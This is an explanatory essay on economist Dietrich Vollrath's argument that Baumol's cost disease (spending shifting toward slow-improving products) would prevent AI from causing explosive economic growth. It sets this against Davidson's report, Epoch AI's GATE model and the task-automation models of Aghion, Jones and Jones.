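# Dietrich Vollrath on Baumol's cost disease as a limit on AI-driven growth

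## Baumol's cost disease and Vollrath's explanation of slow growth

Dietrich Vollrath is an economist at the University of Houston who studies long-run growth and co-wrote a popular textbook on it with Charles I. Jones. He does not expect artificial intelligence to cause explosive growth, which in this debate means world output growing by more than 30% a year. He has said little about the question. In 2021 he reviewed a report on AI and growth that Tom Davidson wrote for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. On 11 July 2023 he published "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" on his *Economic Growth Blog* and answered "No" in the subtitle. His reason is that people shift their spending from whatever becomes cheap to whatever stays hard to improve, so fast progress in one part of the economy adds less and less to overall growth.

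The mechanism behind this is Baumol's cost disease. Products whose productivity (output per unit of input) grows slowly become relatively expensive, usually take a rising share of spending, and so slow the growth of the whole economy. Vollrath had used the idea in *Fully Grown: Why a Stagnant Economy Is a Sign of Success* (2020), a book on why US growth slowed after 2000.

### Why a string quartet gets dearer

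The economist William Baumol developed the idea in the 1960s, at first with William Bowen in a study of the finances of the performing arts. Their 1966 book, in a passage New Music USA reprints in *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, gives the now well-known example of a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which takes about three hours of labour to perform. Nobody has found a way to reduce that by much.

The economist Alex Tabarrok illustrated the effect with figures in *The Baumol Effect* (2019), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. A Beethoven quartet took four players 40 minutes, or 2.66 hours of labour, in both 1826 and 2010. Over that period workers elsewhere came to produce far more per hour, and the average production wage rose from $1.14 to $26.44 an hour after inflation. Musicians' pay has to roughly keep up, because a cellist who could earn much more in another job will eventually take it.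 The labour cost therefore rose 23-fold, from about $3 to about $70, for the same performance. A factory pays the higher wage too, but it gets more output from each hour, which offsets the increase.

Baumol built a small model of this in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). The economy has a stagnant sector, where an hour of labour always produces the same output *a*, and a progressive sector, where output per hour starts at *b* and grows at a constant rate *r*. Both sectors pay the same wage, and labour is the only cost. After *t* years, a unit of stagnant output costs (*b*/*a*)e^(*rt*) times as much as a unit of progressive output, and this ratio rises without limit.

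Baumol argued that a whole sector can be stagnant because labour in some activities is more or less the product itself, while in others it is only a means to the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it, but a pupil, a patient or a concertgoer is buying somebody's time. In *Baumol's Cost Disease*, a chapter of *Fully Grown*, Vollrath adds the example of a one-hour yoga class, which no instructor can give in less time. Both economists treat the difference as one of degree. An instructor can let more people into the class, for example, until it is too large for her to correct anyone's form.

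US prices fit the pattern. According to Vollrath's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, higher education was nearly twelve times as expensive in 2016 as in 1980, and health care was almost five times as expensive. Clothing and household durables cost about the same in both years.

Tabarrok points out that "disease" is a poor name for this. The quartet is more expensive only because an hour of work now buys much more of everything else, so society can afford more music as well as more cars than before.

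### From dearer services to slower growth

The argument so far is about prices. It does not imply that growth of the whole economy slows down, though people often confuse the two claims. After Baumol's death in 2017, Chicago Booth polled a panel of US economists on the claim about prices, without mentioning aggregate growth in the question. *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* reports that 59% agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services cost more (88% with answers weighted by confidence).

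Baumol's own paper describes a case where the first claim holds but the second fails. If people always spend the same fraction of their income on each sector, they buy less of the stagnant products relative to everything else as those products become more expensive. Each sector keeps the same share of the labour force, so growth does not slow. Stagnant output shrinks toward zero relative to output in the rest of the economy, and Baumol thought something like this had happened to fine hand-made pottery and large stately houses.

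Growth slows if people insist on consuming the two kinds of output in a fixed proportion. Labour then has to keep moving into the stagnant sector to maintain that proportion. Baumol showed that the growth rate becomes *r*/(1 + *K*e^(*rt*)), where *K* is a constant that depends on the proportion. This rate equals *r* multiplied by the fraction of workers still in the progressive sector, and it falls toward zero as that fraction shrinks.

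That is a special case of a more general rule, which the economist Matt Clancy states in his summary of Vollrath's book, *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*. Productivity growth in the whole economy is the average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of spending. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If people spend 60% on goods and 40% on services, the average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2%. If the shares move to 30% and 70%, the average falls to 1.6%, even though neither sector has slowed down. These shares are close to the real ones. By Vollrath's figures, services made up about 40% of US consumer spending in 1950 and about 70% in 2017.

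Relative prices and income can both change the shares. If services become more expensive relative to goods and people cut back on them less than proportionally, services take a larger share of spending. In that case, goods and services are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Even if prices don't change, people who become richer may spend a larger fraction of their money on services, because a household wants only a limited number of goods such as refrigerators.

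Vollrath's chapter relies on the income cause, but its main worked example is about prices. Everyone wants one hour of yoga with every head of lettuce, each takes an hour of work, and there are twenty hours of work available, so people consume ten of each. If a head of lettuce then takes only half an hour, people consume 13.3 of each, and yoga uses 13.3 hours of work instead of ten. Labour has moved out of the industry that improved. Income has no separate effect here, because at given prices these consumers would divide any extra money between the two goods in the same proportions as before. If lettuce productivity keeps doubling, the first doubling raises consumption by 33%, the second by 20% and the third by 11%, and people can never consume more than twenty hours of yoga.

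Vollrath's imagined reform of health care is a better example of the income cause. It gives every American the same care as now for $5,000 less a year. Some people would use the savings to buy a car, but Vollrath expects much of the money to go back into services such as college, day care, holidays and further medical treatment. The income cause operates whenever people get richer, even when improvements in services are what made them richer, so unlike the price cause it doesn't need a continuing gap in productivity growth between the sectors.

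Both seem to have been at work. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2006), William Nordhaus studied US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that the relative prices of stagnant industries rose while their relative real output fell. Their share of the economy still grew, so their relative prices must have risen by more than enough to offset the fall in relative output. He also found that these shifts tended to lower overall productivity growth, which directly supports the second claim. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi report that a model can match the postwar US record only if goods and services are poor substitutes and services are also luxuries.

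### The accounting in *Fully Grown*

US output per head grew by 2.25% a year from 1950 to 2000 and by 1.00% a year from 2000 to 2016. Vollrath sets out to explain this drop of 1.25 percentage points. His slides for a January 2021 webinar, *Fully Grown* (2021), give the final tally. The percentages are calculated from his figures.

| Cause | Percentage points | Part of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
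| Smaller families and ageing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Shift of spending from goods to services | 0.20 | 16% |
| Less movement of workers and capital between firms | 0.15 | 12% |
| Less geographic mobility | 0.10 | 8% |
| Taxes and regulation, trade, inequality | 0 | 0% |

The first row covers the number of workers per head of population. This ratio added 0.45 points a year to growth while baby boomers and women were entering the labour force, but subtracted 0.35 after 2000, a difference of 0.80 points. Schooling also rose more slowly than before. Counting the whole change in human capital (the quantity and skill of labour per person), demography and education together account for 1.11 points. Vollrath uses 0.80 in the tally and mentions 1.11 as a possibility.

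Clancy notes that the 0.80 leaves about 0.45 points for explanations related to capital and productivity. The 0.45 is the sum of the next three rows, including the 0.20 for services.

The three causes that work through productivity add up to 0.45 points, but in the same slides measured productivity growth falls by only 0.25 points, from 1.51% to 1.26% a year. The mismatch arises mostly because the tally leaves out the slower growth of schooling. If human capital is counted at its full 1.11 points, little is left to explain. The shift to services therefore accounts for about a sixth of the slowdown in output per head, but it could account for most of the slowdown in productivity, depending on how much is attributed to the other two causes.

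Other estimates are similar. In a 2020 essay for the London School of Economics, *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, Vollrath puts the effect at 0.2 to 0.25 points. Duernecker and colleagues calculate that labour productivity growth fell by 0.9 points between 1947–1967 and 1987–2007, but would have fallen by only 0.6 if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947. The cost disease therefore accounts for 0.3 points, a third of the decline, though they expect a milder effect in future.

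### A sign of success, and the reviewers' doubts

Vollrath argues that the two largest causes of slow growth came from successes, though he does not think slow growth is good in itself. Families became smaller because living standards rose, contraception improved and more careers opened to women. Spending moved to services because manufacturers and farmers became so productive that goods no longer take up most of a household's budget. He asks readers what they would give up to have 4% growth back. Destroying half of all cars, couches and houses would bring it back for a while, since people would rush to replace them and spending would return to goods. He does not attribute everything in the table to success, and the slides list the declines in reallocation and mobility under "Failures(?)".

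Most reviewers accepted the demographic part, though not all of it. In *Is this the secret of successful slowing?* (2020), John Edwards objected that long averages hide two recessions, and that the share of working-age Americans in the labour force fell by more than four percentage points after 2000. That fall looks to him partly like a failure to find new work for people who had lost factory jobs. Vollrath's answer on the recessions is that growth is still at least a percentage point lower when those years are excluded, according to a passage David Murphy quotes in his Open Letters Review notice of the book. The objection about participation seems harder to dismiss, because it concerns the largest item in the table.

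The services part of Vollrath's explanation drew a more basic objection. Edward Glaeser, a Harvard economist whose Wall Street Journal review the Manhattan Institute republished, grants that barbers and string quartets may be unable to raise their productivity, but thinks few services need a fixed amount of labour. He sees room for robust productivity growth in health care, hospitality and construction, and suspects that regulation holds it back. José Luis Ricón similarly argues on his blog Nintil that education and health care are insufficiently automated, so rich countries are far from fully grown. Alwyn Young goes further in *Structural Transformation, the Mismeasurement of Productivity Growth, and the Cost Disease of Services* (2014). He argues that if the people best suited to service work are already doing it, an expanding service sector must hire less suitable workers, which by itself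 lowers its measured productivity. His estimates are imprecise, but they leave it plausible that goods and services have similar underlying rates of productivity growth.

If Glaeser or Young is right, the past shift into services may still have slowed growth, but there is less reason to think that services must stay slow. This matters for what the book can show about AI. Mike Jakeman, reviewing it for *strategy+business*, reports that Vollrath doubted self-driving cars or 3D printing would transform growth, partly because more efficient production of goods would only speed up the move to services. Vollrath's 2023 post on AI takes a similar view. But the effect he measured is 0.20 points a year, over decades in which no large sector improved explosively. In the invented economy above, with 70% of spending on services, raising goods productivity growth from 3% to 30% a year would raise average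 growth from 1.6% to 9.7%. Only a further move of spending out of goods would bring it down again, and it is hard to tell from the US record since 1950 how fast that would happen.

The example also assumes that AI would not automate services. In *The Slowdown We Wanted*, his second post on the book, Clancy thought it more likely that AI would take over many of the jobs that now require human attention.

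## Why uneven progress across products would slow growth

Vollrath first applied the cost disease to AI in his review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson put the probability of explosive growth before 2100 at about 30%. His main argument is that AI able to replace workers would restore an old feedback loop. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, but a richer economy could build more AI systems instead.

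Vollrath accepted much of this. He thought the best argument for explosive growth was that AI could do research, since the number of human researchers limits how fast new ideas arrive. If the stock of AI grew by 20% a year, compared with at most 2% for human researchers, productivity growth might rise about tenfold. But when asked on the review form how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace humans in all tasks, he answered roughly 0% for output and perhaps 20% for productivity.

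He gave two reasons for the 0%. One is that people might use much of the gain in productivity to work less. The other is about demand, and it has five steps:

1. AI will improve some products faster than others. Vollrath finds it unbelievable that it could improve every product at exactly the same rate.
2. People treat broad groups of products as complements. One pair of shoes can replace another, but shoes can't replace a concert, and people want some of both.
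3. The spending share of a product that becomes cheaper relative to its complements therefore falls.
4. Growth of the whole economy is an average weighted by these shares.
5. Overall growth therefore drifts toward the rate of the slowest product.

If productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, the average growth rate moves toward 10%. If the rates are 100% and 0%, the average moves toward zero. Explosive growth may in this sense "eat itself", as Vollrath put it.

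Vollrath also listed ways he could be wrong. AI might raise productivity quickly in every product, by 20% a year even in the slowest. Products might not be complements. Or AI might create new kinds of product, which would attract spending and keep growth high for a while. It is less clear how his 20% figure for productivity fits in, because the demand argument applies to the whole economy's productivity as much as to its output.

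### The elasticity of substitution

How far spending moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of quantities people buy when the price ratio changes by 1%. Suppose product A becomes 10% cheaper relative to product B. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 5% more of A relative to B. That doesn't make up for the lower price, so relative spending on A falls by about 5%. With an elasticity of one, they buy about 10% more, and spending shares stay the same. With an elasticity of two, they buy about 20% more, and A's share of spending rises.

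A small invented economy shows what this does to growth. Labour is the only input, and people start by spending equally on A and B. Productivity in A doubles every year, while productivity in B never improves. Both industries pay the same wage, so each price is one divided by productivity. The price of A, *p*, halves every year and the price of B, *q*, stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price index is

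(½√*p* + ½√*q*)²

Total wages don't change in these units, so real output is one divided by the index. After *t* years, real output is 4/(1 + 2^(−*t*/2))² times its starting level.

Output grows by 37% in the first year, 13% in the fifth and 2.5% in the tenth. By then it is 3.8 times its starting level, and it can never exceed 4 times. People consume 62 times as much of A as they did at the start, but only about twice as much of B, even though 97% of the workforce now makes B. Productivity in A still doubles every year, but this now adds little to total output.

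The result is very different at other elasticities:

| Elasticity | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Share of spending on A after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.5% | 3.8 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 27% | 18 | 33% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | almost 100% | 513 | 99.9% |

An elasticity of zero means that people insist on fixed proportions, as in Vollrath's example of yoga and lettuce. Growth eventually falls to the rate of the slowest product if the elasticity is below one, and rises toward the rate of the fastest if it is above one. But the fall can take a long time. At 0.9 the two products are complements, as Vollrath's argument requires, yet growth is still 27% in the tenth year and output can rise about a thousandfold before it stops growing. The argument therefore needs the products to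 be fairly strong complements.

### The boom before the slowdown

Even at 0.5, output nearly quadruples in ten years, a rise no large economy has ever achieved. Growth does slow, but only after a large temporary boom.

The size of the boom also depends on how much people spend on the slow product at the start. If B begins with 10% of spending instead of half, and the elasticity is again 0.5, the ceiling on output is 100 times the starting level instead of 4 times. Growth stays above 30% for eight years, by which time output has risen about 41-fold.

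Davidson makes this point by supposing that machines can do everything except care for people, because people want a human to do that. In the long run most spending goes to carers, and further progress elsewhere adds little to growth. But carers are a small part of the economy at first. Until spending on them becomes a large fraction of the total, output of everything else can grow extremely fast, and growth of total output can be explosive. Whether growth reaches 30% depends on how quickly machines take over the other work, how fast the economy can build the machines, and how important care is at the start. The research group Epoch AI, in *Explosive Growth from AI*, likewise finds that rapid automation, in less than about ten years, could produce a short surge of explosive growth even if some work still needs people.

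Vollrath noted in his review that the faster A improves, the sooner overall growth falls to B's rate. That is correct, but faster progress also makes growth faster during the boom. In the first example, if productivity in A quadrupled every year, output would grow by 78% in the first year and 44% in the second, and would approach the same ceiling.

Davidson raised a related objection when he and Vollrath corresponded about the review. Average world income was only about a sixth of the US average. If AI let the rest of the world catch up, output would rise sixfold, and it is hard to see why a lack of demand would prevent that. Vollrath agreed that this was a good counterargument. Billions of people still lack the durable goods that Americans have, so the effects of demand might be small for some time. He added that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for these effects to matter,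 though he allowed that this might still be a century away. At 30% a year, a sixfold rise takes about seven years. That would be explosive growth by Davidson's definition, so after this concession the demand argument alone does not seem to support a near-zero probability of explosive growth.

They disagreed more about the very rich. Davidson pointed out that some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average, which suggests that everyone else could consume far more. Vollrath replied that Jeff Bezos may have 60,000 times his wealth but surely doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He guessed that Bezos reinvests most of his income and spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of labour by design, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn.

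The part about consumption fits the cost disease well, but the part about investment is weaker. Although buying existing shares adds nothing to output, new factories and equipment count as output, so an economy that reinvests most of its income could still grow quickly.

### Are products really complements?

Vollrath's evidence that products are complements is the long shift of spending from goods to services. This is good evidence about those two groups, but weaker evidence about what happens when some services improve much faster than others. That case matters more now that services make up about four fifths of the US economy.

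Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) studied that case in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*. They first made the same kind of fixed-mix comparison as in their CEPR column, for 63 US industries from 1949 to 2019. The shift between industries lowered total factor productivity growth by 0.24 percentage points a year and labour productivity growth by 0.16 points. The effect on total factor productivity growth was largest in the 1980s, at 0.48 points, and fell to 0.13 points by the 2010s.

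They then divided services into "progressive" ones, such as telecommunications, air transport and retail, and "stagnant" ones, such as hospitals, schools and restaurants. After the war, labour productivity grew by 2.35% a year in the progressive group and 0.33% in the stagnant group. They chose the elasticities that best matched how spending had shifted among goods and the two groups since 1947. The elasticity between goods and services was 0.269, which makes them strong complements, as Vollrath supposed. The elasticity between the two groups of services was 1.029, which makes them weak substitutes. Estimates of this elasticity from household spending surveys are also above one.

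To forecast the effect of the cost disease, Duernecker and colleagues ran the model forward to 2089 with productivity in each sector growing as it had from 1999 to 2019. Labour productivity growth falls from 0.81% a year in the first two decades to 0.74% in the last two. Even if stagnant services stop improving, it falls only from 0.73% to 0.65%. The decline is small because goods have already shrunk to about a fifth of the economy, which leaves little spending to move out of them, and because the balance between stagnant services and the rest hardly changes.

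For AI, the elasticity estimate of 1.029 matters more than the forecast, because the forecast assumes that productivity keeps growing at its recent slow rates. If AI mainly improved progressive services, falling prices would barely reduce their share of spending, because the elasticity is so close to one. That case is close to the row of the table where growth stays at 41%.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding, though. In the same model, stagnant services are luxuries. A 1% rise in their relative price lowers relative spending on them by about 0.03%, but a 1% rise in overall consumption raises it by about 0.1%. A boom that made people much richer would therefore probably still move spending toward stagnant services, but slowly. The finding may also depend on how the economists grouped services. When they split services into six sectors instead of two, the substitution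 parameters were all between zero and one, and the forecast decline in growth doubled to 0.14 points. Nobody has observed price changes as large as those AI would have to cause.

Davidson suggested another exception. Countries competing for power might spend more on weapons as AI made them better and cheaper, because each wants more of them than its rivals have. Vollrath agreed. When people or governments spend more on whatever becomes cheaper, overall growth moves toward the rate of the fastest-improving products instead of the slowest.

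Davidson also doubts that everyone would insist on human workers in the same way. If even one group didn't mind machines doing the work, its part of the economy could grow explosively and raise world output. That seems possible, but the group would have to supply most of its own needs without the slow sectors everyone else relies on.

### How slow the slowest products would be

People who expect explosive growth often reply that AI doesn't have to improve every product equally, as long as it improves the slowest important ones fast enough. Vollrath made much the same point when he acknowledged that the economy might settle at a minimum rate of 20%. His remark about exactly equal progress therefore makes the opposing view sound more demanding than it is. The two sides disagree about how fast the slowest products could improve.

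Vollrath expected some products to improve very little. AI might invent a lighter material that makes aeroplanes cheaper, but he asked how it would improve a massage parlour, a restaurant meal or an exercise class. He also thought that people would sometimes refuse an improvement. He did not want a meal out with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He predicted, in what he called pure speculation, that rapid progress elsewhere would lead more people to make things by hand and use the inefficiency as a selling point.

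One counterargument uses a thought experiment about a world with 100,000 times as many people, where the extra people work but consume nothing. Such a world would presumably make fast progress in nearly every industry at once, and advanced AI with capable robots might have a similar effect. This is persuasive for industries where customers care only about the result, but not for products like the restaurant meal, where the slowness is part of what customers want. The share of total spending that goes to such products is an empirical question, and Vollrath gave no estimate.

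Critics also object that someone in a farming society could have used the same argument to conclude that growth of 3% a year was impossible, since many products had hardly improved for centuries. Yet growth did rise, because people found ways to improve many of those products and invented new ones. This objection works against the claim that the cost disease by itself limits growth to its present rate. The cost disease pulls growth toward the rate of the products that improve slowest, but that rate can change, and one has to estimate it separately.

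Vollrath agreed that past growth rates don't rule out faster growth, and that someone relying on them in 1750 would have wrongly predicted no growth. He was equally doubtful about extending the long historical acceleration into the future. He gave the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year and would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate.

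The history of computing better supports Vollrath's argument. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who also reviewed Davidson's report, noted that the number of calculations a given amount of money buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades. Over that time, productivity growth in the US economy has, if anything, slowed. Computing reached almost every industry, but that wasn't enough to speed up the rest of the economy. Defenders of Davidson's report can answer that computers did only a narrow range of work, while the AI in his scenario could do nearly all work.

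### The objection to Epoch's GATE model

The same dispute came up over GATE, a model that Epoch AI built to simulate investment in AI, automation and economic growth. It can produce growth of 30% a year or more. Critics objected that it leaves out the cost disease by design, because people in the model consume only one good, which is equivalent to many goods that are perfect substitutes. They therefore can't move their spending from cheap products to expensive ones.

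The objection is partly right. GATE does have complements, but they are the many tasks needed to produce its single good, and a task that machines can't yet do holds back the rest. Similarly, in Davidson's example of a cheese sandwich, machines that make bread and cheese faster don't produce more sandwiches if somebody still has to assemble each one by hand. In a review of the model that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised it for taking such bottlenecks seriously. But he noted that one fixed number sets how strongly the tasks complement each other, and he suspected that the results might change if that number varied over time or across the economy.

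The formula in the example above would work whether the complements are tasks inside a factory or products in a shopping basket. So GATE includes a version of the cost disease as long as some tasks still need people.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* answers the charge that GATE omits important constraints by arguing that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that modellers who keep adding them to bring growth down may simply be forcing the result they want. That is a fair warning about unmeasured bottlenecks, but it is less convincing for the cost disease, which economists have measured in decades of US data. The omission matters most once machines can do every task. At that point the cost disease can no longer slow growth in GATE, but a real restaurant meal could still be slow because diners like it that way.

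## The task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, and the case of full automation

GATE is a large simulation, but Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) set out the same logic in an older, simpler model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they treat AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation and ask what Baumol's cost disease implies for it. Ben Jones is the Northwestern economist who reviewed Davidson's report, and Charles I. Jones, of Stanford, wrote the growth textbook with Vollrath.

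### Steady growth from steady automation

In the model, total output is

*Y* = *A*(∫ *X*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Here *X*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, the integral adds up all the tasks, and *A* is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ therefore makes the tasks complements, and ρ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5. One unit of labour does one unit of any task until machines can do it. After that, one unit of capital does it instead.

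Suppose machines can do a fraction β of the tasks. The economy spreads its capital *K* evenly over those and its labour *L* evenly over the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5 and *A* set to 1, output is

*Y* = 1 / (β²/*K* + (1 − β)²/*L*)

If capital is very plentiful, the first term almost disappears and output is close to *L*/(1 − β)². Extra machines then add very little, because the tasks that still need people limit output. Output can keep growing only if machines take over more tasks.

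If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the remaining fraction, 1 − β, shrinks to 0.99 of its previous size each year, and output grows by a factor of 1/0.99², or about 2% a year. One factor of 0.99 arises because the same number of workers is spread over fewer tasks, so each task gets more labour. The other arises because fewer slow tasks hold back the total. In general, growth equals the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity. Capital doesn't need to be plentiful, since with a constant saving rate it ends up growing at the same 2%.

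Growth is steady even as machines take over most of the tasks. Starting from none, they do half after 69 years and 90% after 229. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are essential and scarce. This could explain why two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth. But the result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If the machines also keep improving, then growth, capital's share, or both will tend to rise.

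Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks. They had a language model list the tasks in several US industries and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. In private business as a whole, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year after 1950. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the rule above implies that the effective productivity of labour grew by 2.4% a year, close to the actual figure of 2.3%. But this match depends on the language model's judgements. If the true automation rate was half as high, automation would explain only about half of the growth.

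### What production needs and what consumers want

Vollrath's argument parallels the one in the task model, but his bottleneck comes from consumers wanting some of every kind of product rather than from producers having to complete every task.

Under full automation, the need for labour no longer limits output in either the task model or GATE, but Vollrath's bottleneck can remain.

Aghion and colleagues also describe a bottleneck, closer to Vollrath's, that could remain after full automation. Machines might do every task but improve very little at some essential ones. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. If AI made some tasks infinitely productive but could not improve the others, output would depend entirely on the others. But a limit on efficiency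 does not by itself limit quantity. If machines can do the remaining tasks cheaply, people can build more power plants and output can keep growing.

### Ben Jones's review

Ben Jones doubted in his 2021 review that this kind of expansion would work for everything. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town sooner, and may cause more traffic. Shortening the trip requires inventing a faster way to travel. Research might help, but it has its own bottlenecks. For example, an AI that needed a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories would have to wait years for one.

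He considered growth of 30% a year very unlikely, mainly because of the cost disease. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Such machines have made corn so cheap that further progress hardly affects GDP, and farming has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent. His other example was Moore's law, the rapid fall in the cost of computing. It has done much less for generating electricity, mining, or mending a window or a broken leg, and these now make up more of the economy.

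Neither example is strong evidence about a technology that improves most tasks at once, and Davidson pressed Jones on this in their correspondence. Davidson thought AI could offer everyone as much expert medical advice, teaching and therapy as they wanted, and that this would add a great deal to output before the cost disease limited growth. Jones answered that even if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds and found that output would quadruple.

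The gap comes from the elasticity. In the task model, an elasticity of 0.5 would double output, and Jones's 50% rise corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. A quadrupling allows five years of growth at 30%, while a 50% rise allows less than two. Jones did concede that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained 30% growth.

### When machines can do every task

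Under full automation the output equation reduces to *Y* = *AK*. Output no longer depends on labour, and doubling the machines doubles output. Output then grows at the rate *g* + *sA* − δ, where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* is the fraction of output that people invest, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Because this rate includes *A*, it keeps rising as technology improves.

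That doesn't make growth explosive at once. Suppose people invest 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, technology improves by 2% a year, and machines at first produce a third of their own value annually. Growth then starts at 5.3% a year and takes about 70 years to reach 30%. If automated research raised the improvement in technology to 10% a year, growth would reach 30% in about 12 years. There would be no wait if machines were productive enough from the start, for example if a $50,000 machine did $70,000 worth of work a year.

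Automating research has an even stronger effect. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do all of it, income can in theory become infinite in a finite time. This happens in their model only if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and the evidence they cite suggests that discoveries have on average been getting harder. They add that AI may be much better at finding discoveries, but it doesn't change what there is to find.

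Growth could also become explosive before full automation. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year for growth to reach 30%. That is about seven times the rate Jones and Tonetti measured, and investment would have to keep up. But the past rate need not continue, and Davidson's conclusion is conditional on automation becoming fast enough.

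Jones and Tonetti name several others who have argued that automating both production and research could make growth explode, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. Tom Cunningham makes the case most bluntly in his 2026 draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do every task any human can, including physical work through a robot. By this definition, AGI has not arrived if some bottleneck still requires a person. He therefore reads forecasts of modest growth, including Jones and Tonetti's, as forecasts that AGI is decades away.

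Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers, each equal to a human worker, whose number doubles every year. He says that doubling the effective workforce would raise GDP by a third each year, before counting any new capital, but his assumptions imply 59%. He also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. If it were 0.5, the first doubling would still add 50%, but without more capital, output could never exceed three times its starting level. So the AI workers would also have to build factories and equipment very quickly, which they presumably could if they can do everything people do.

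In his scenario, slow adoption would delay the effect only briefly. After five doublings, the economy could produce 32 times its original output. Even if firms closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output in a year, output would roughly double.

### Charles Jones's 19%

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to delay most of the gain. These are the scarce tasks that limit output when tasks are complements. Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, writes on his blog, Conversable Economist, that the effect on growth will be modest "for a decade or two". In slides for a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones summed up his own view as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

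Taylor reports one of the article's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and this made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for this kind of estimate. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*e*/(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For software, which is about 2% of GDP, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of only 2%. For cognitive labour the gain depends heavily on the elasticity:

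| Elasticity | Gain if cognitive labour is a third of GDP | Gain if it is half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 125% | 300% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 700% |

The 19% figure requires an elasticity of about 0.2 if the share is one half. Taylor doesn't give the elasticity, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, reports that Jones and Tonetti use 0.2. Their March 2026 draft used an elasticity of 0.3 and a share of one third, which happen to give almost the same result.

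Some evidence supports such low values. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% despite an enormous increase in computing power, as one would expect if computing and other inputs are complements. This doesn't show that every pair of tasks has the same low elasticity. Duernecker and colleagues estimated an elasticity slightly above one between the two groups of services, although their estimate concerns what people buy, not how firms produce it.

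The calculation also holds everything else fixed. It assumes that displaced cognitive workers contribute nothing to the remaining tasks, that the capital stock doesn't grow, and that research doesn't speed up. If the displaced workers raised the output of the remaining tasks by half, the gain would be 78% instead of 19%. The 19% is therefore best read as the immediate effect of removing one set of weak links, and is a poor guide to growth over several decades.

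Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. In the fastest scenario in the later slides, growth reaches 13% a year. Bayesian Investor dates that rate to 2040, and himself expects at least 30% by then. He thinks robots will match people at general physical work around 2030, and says this explains nearly all the difference between the forecasts. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That seems too strong, since a shortage of energy or materials could hold back production in the same way.

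### The last few tasks

In a large study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. This is some evidence against Cunningham and Bayesian Investor's view, which implies that economists disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do everything. By Cunningham's reading, the experts thought that rapid AI progress by 2030 would add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth until 2050, compared with slow progress.

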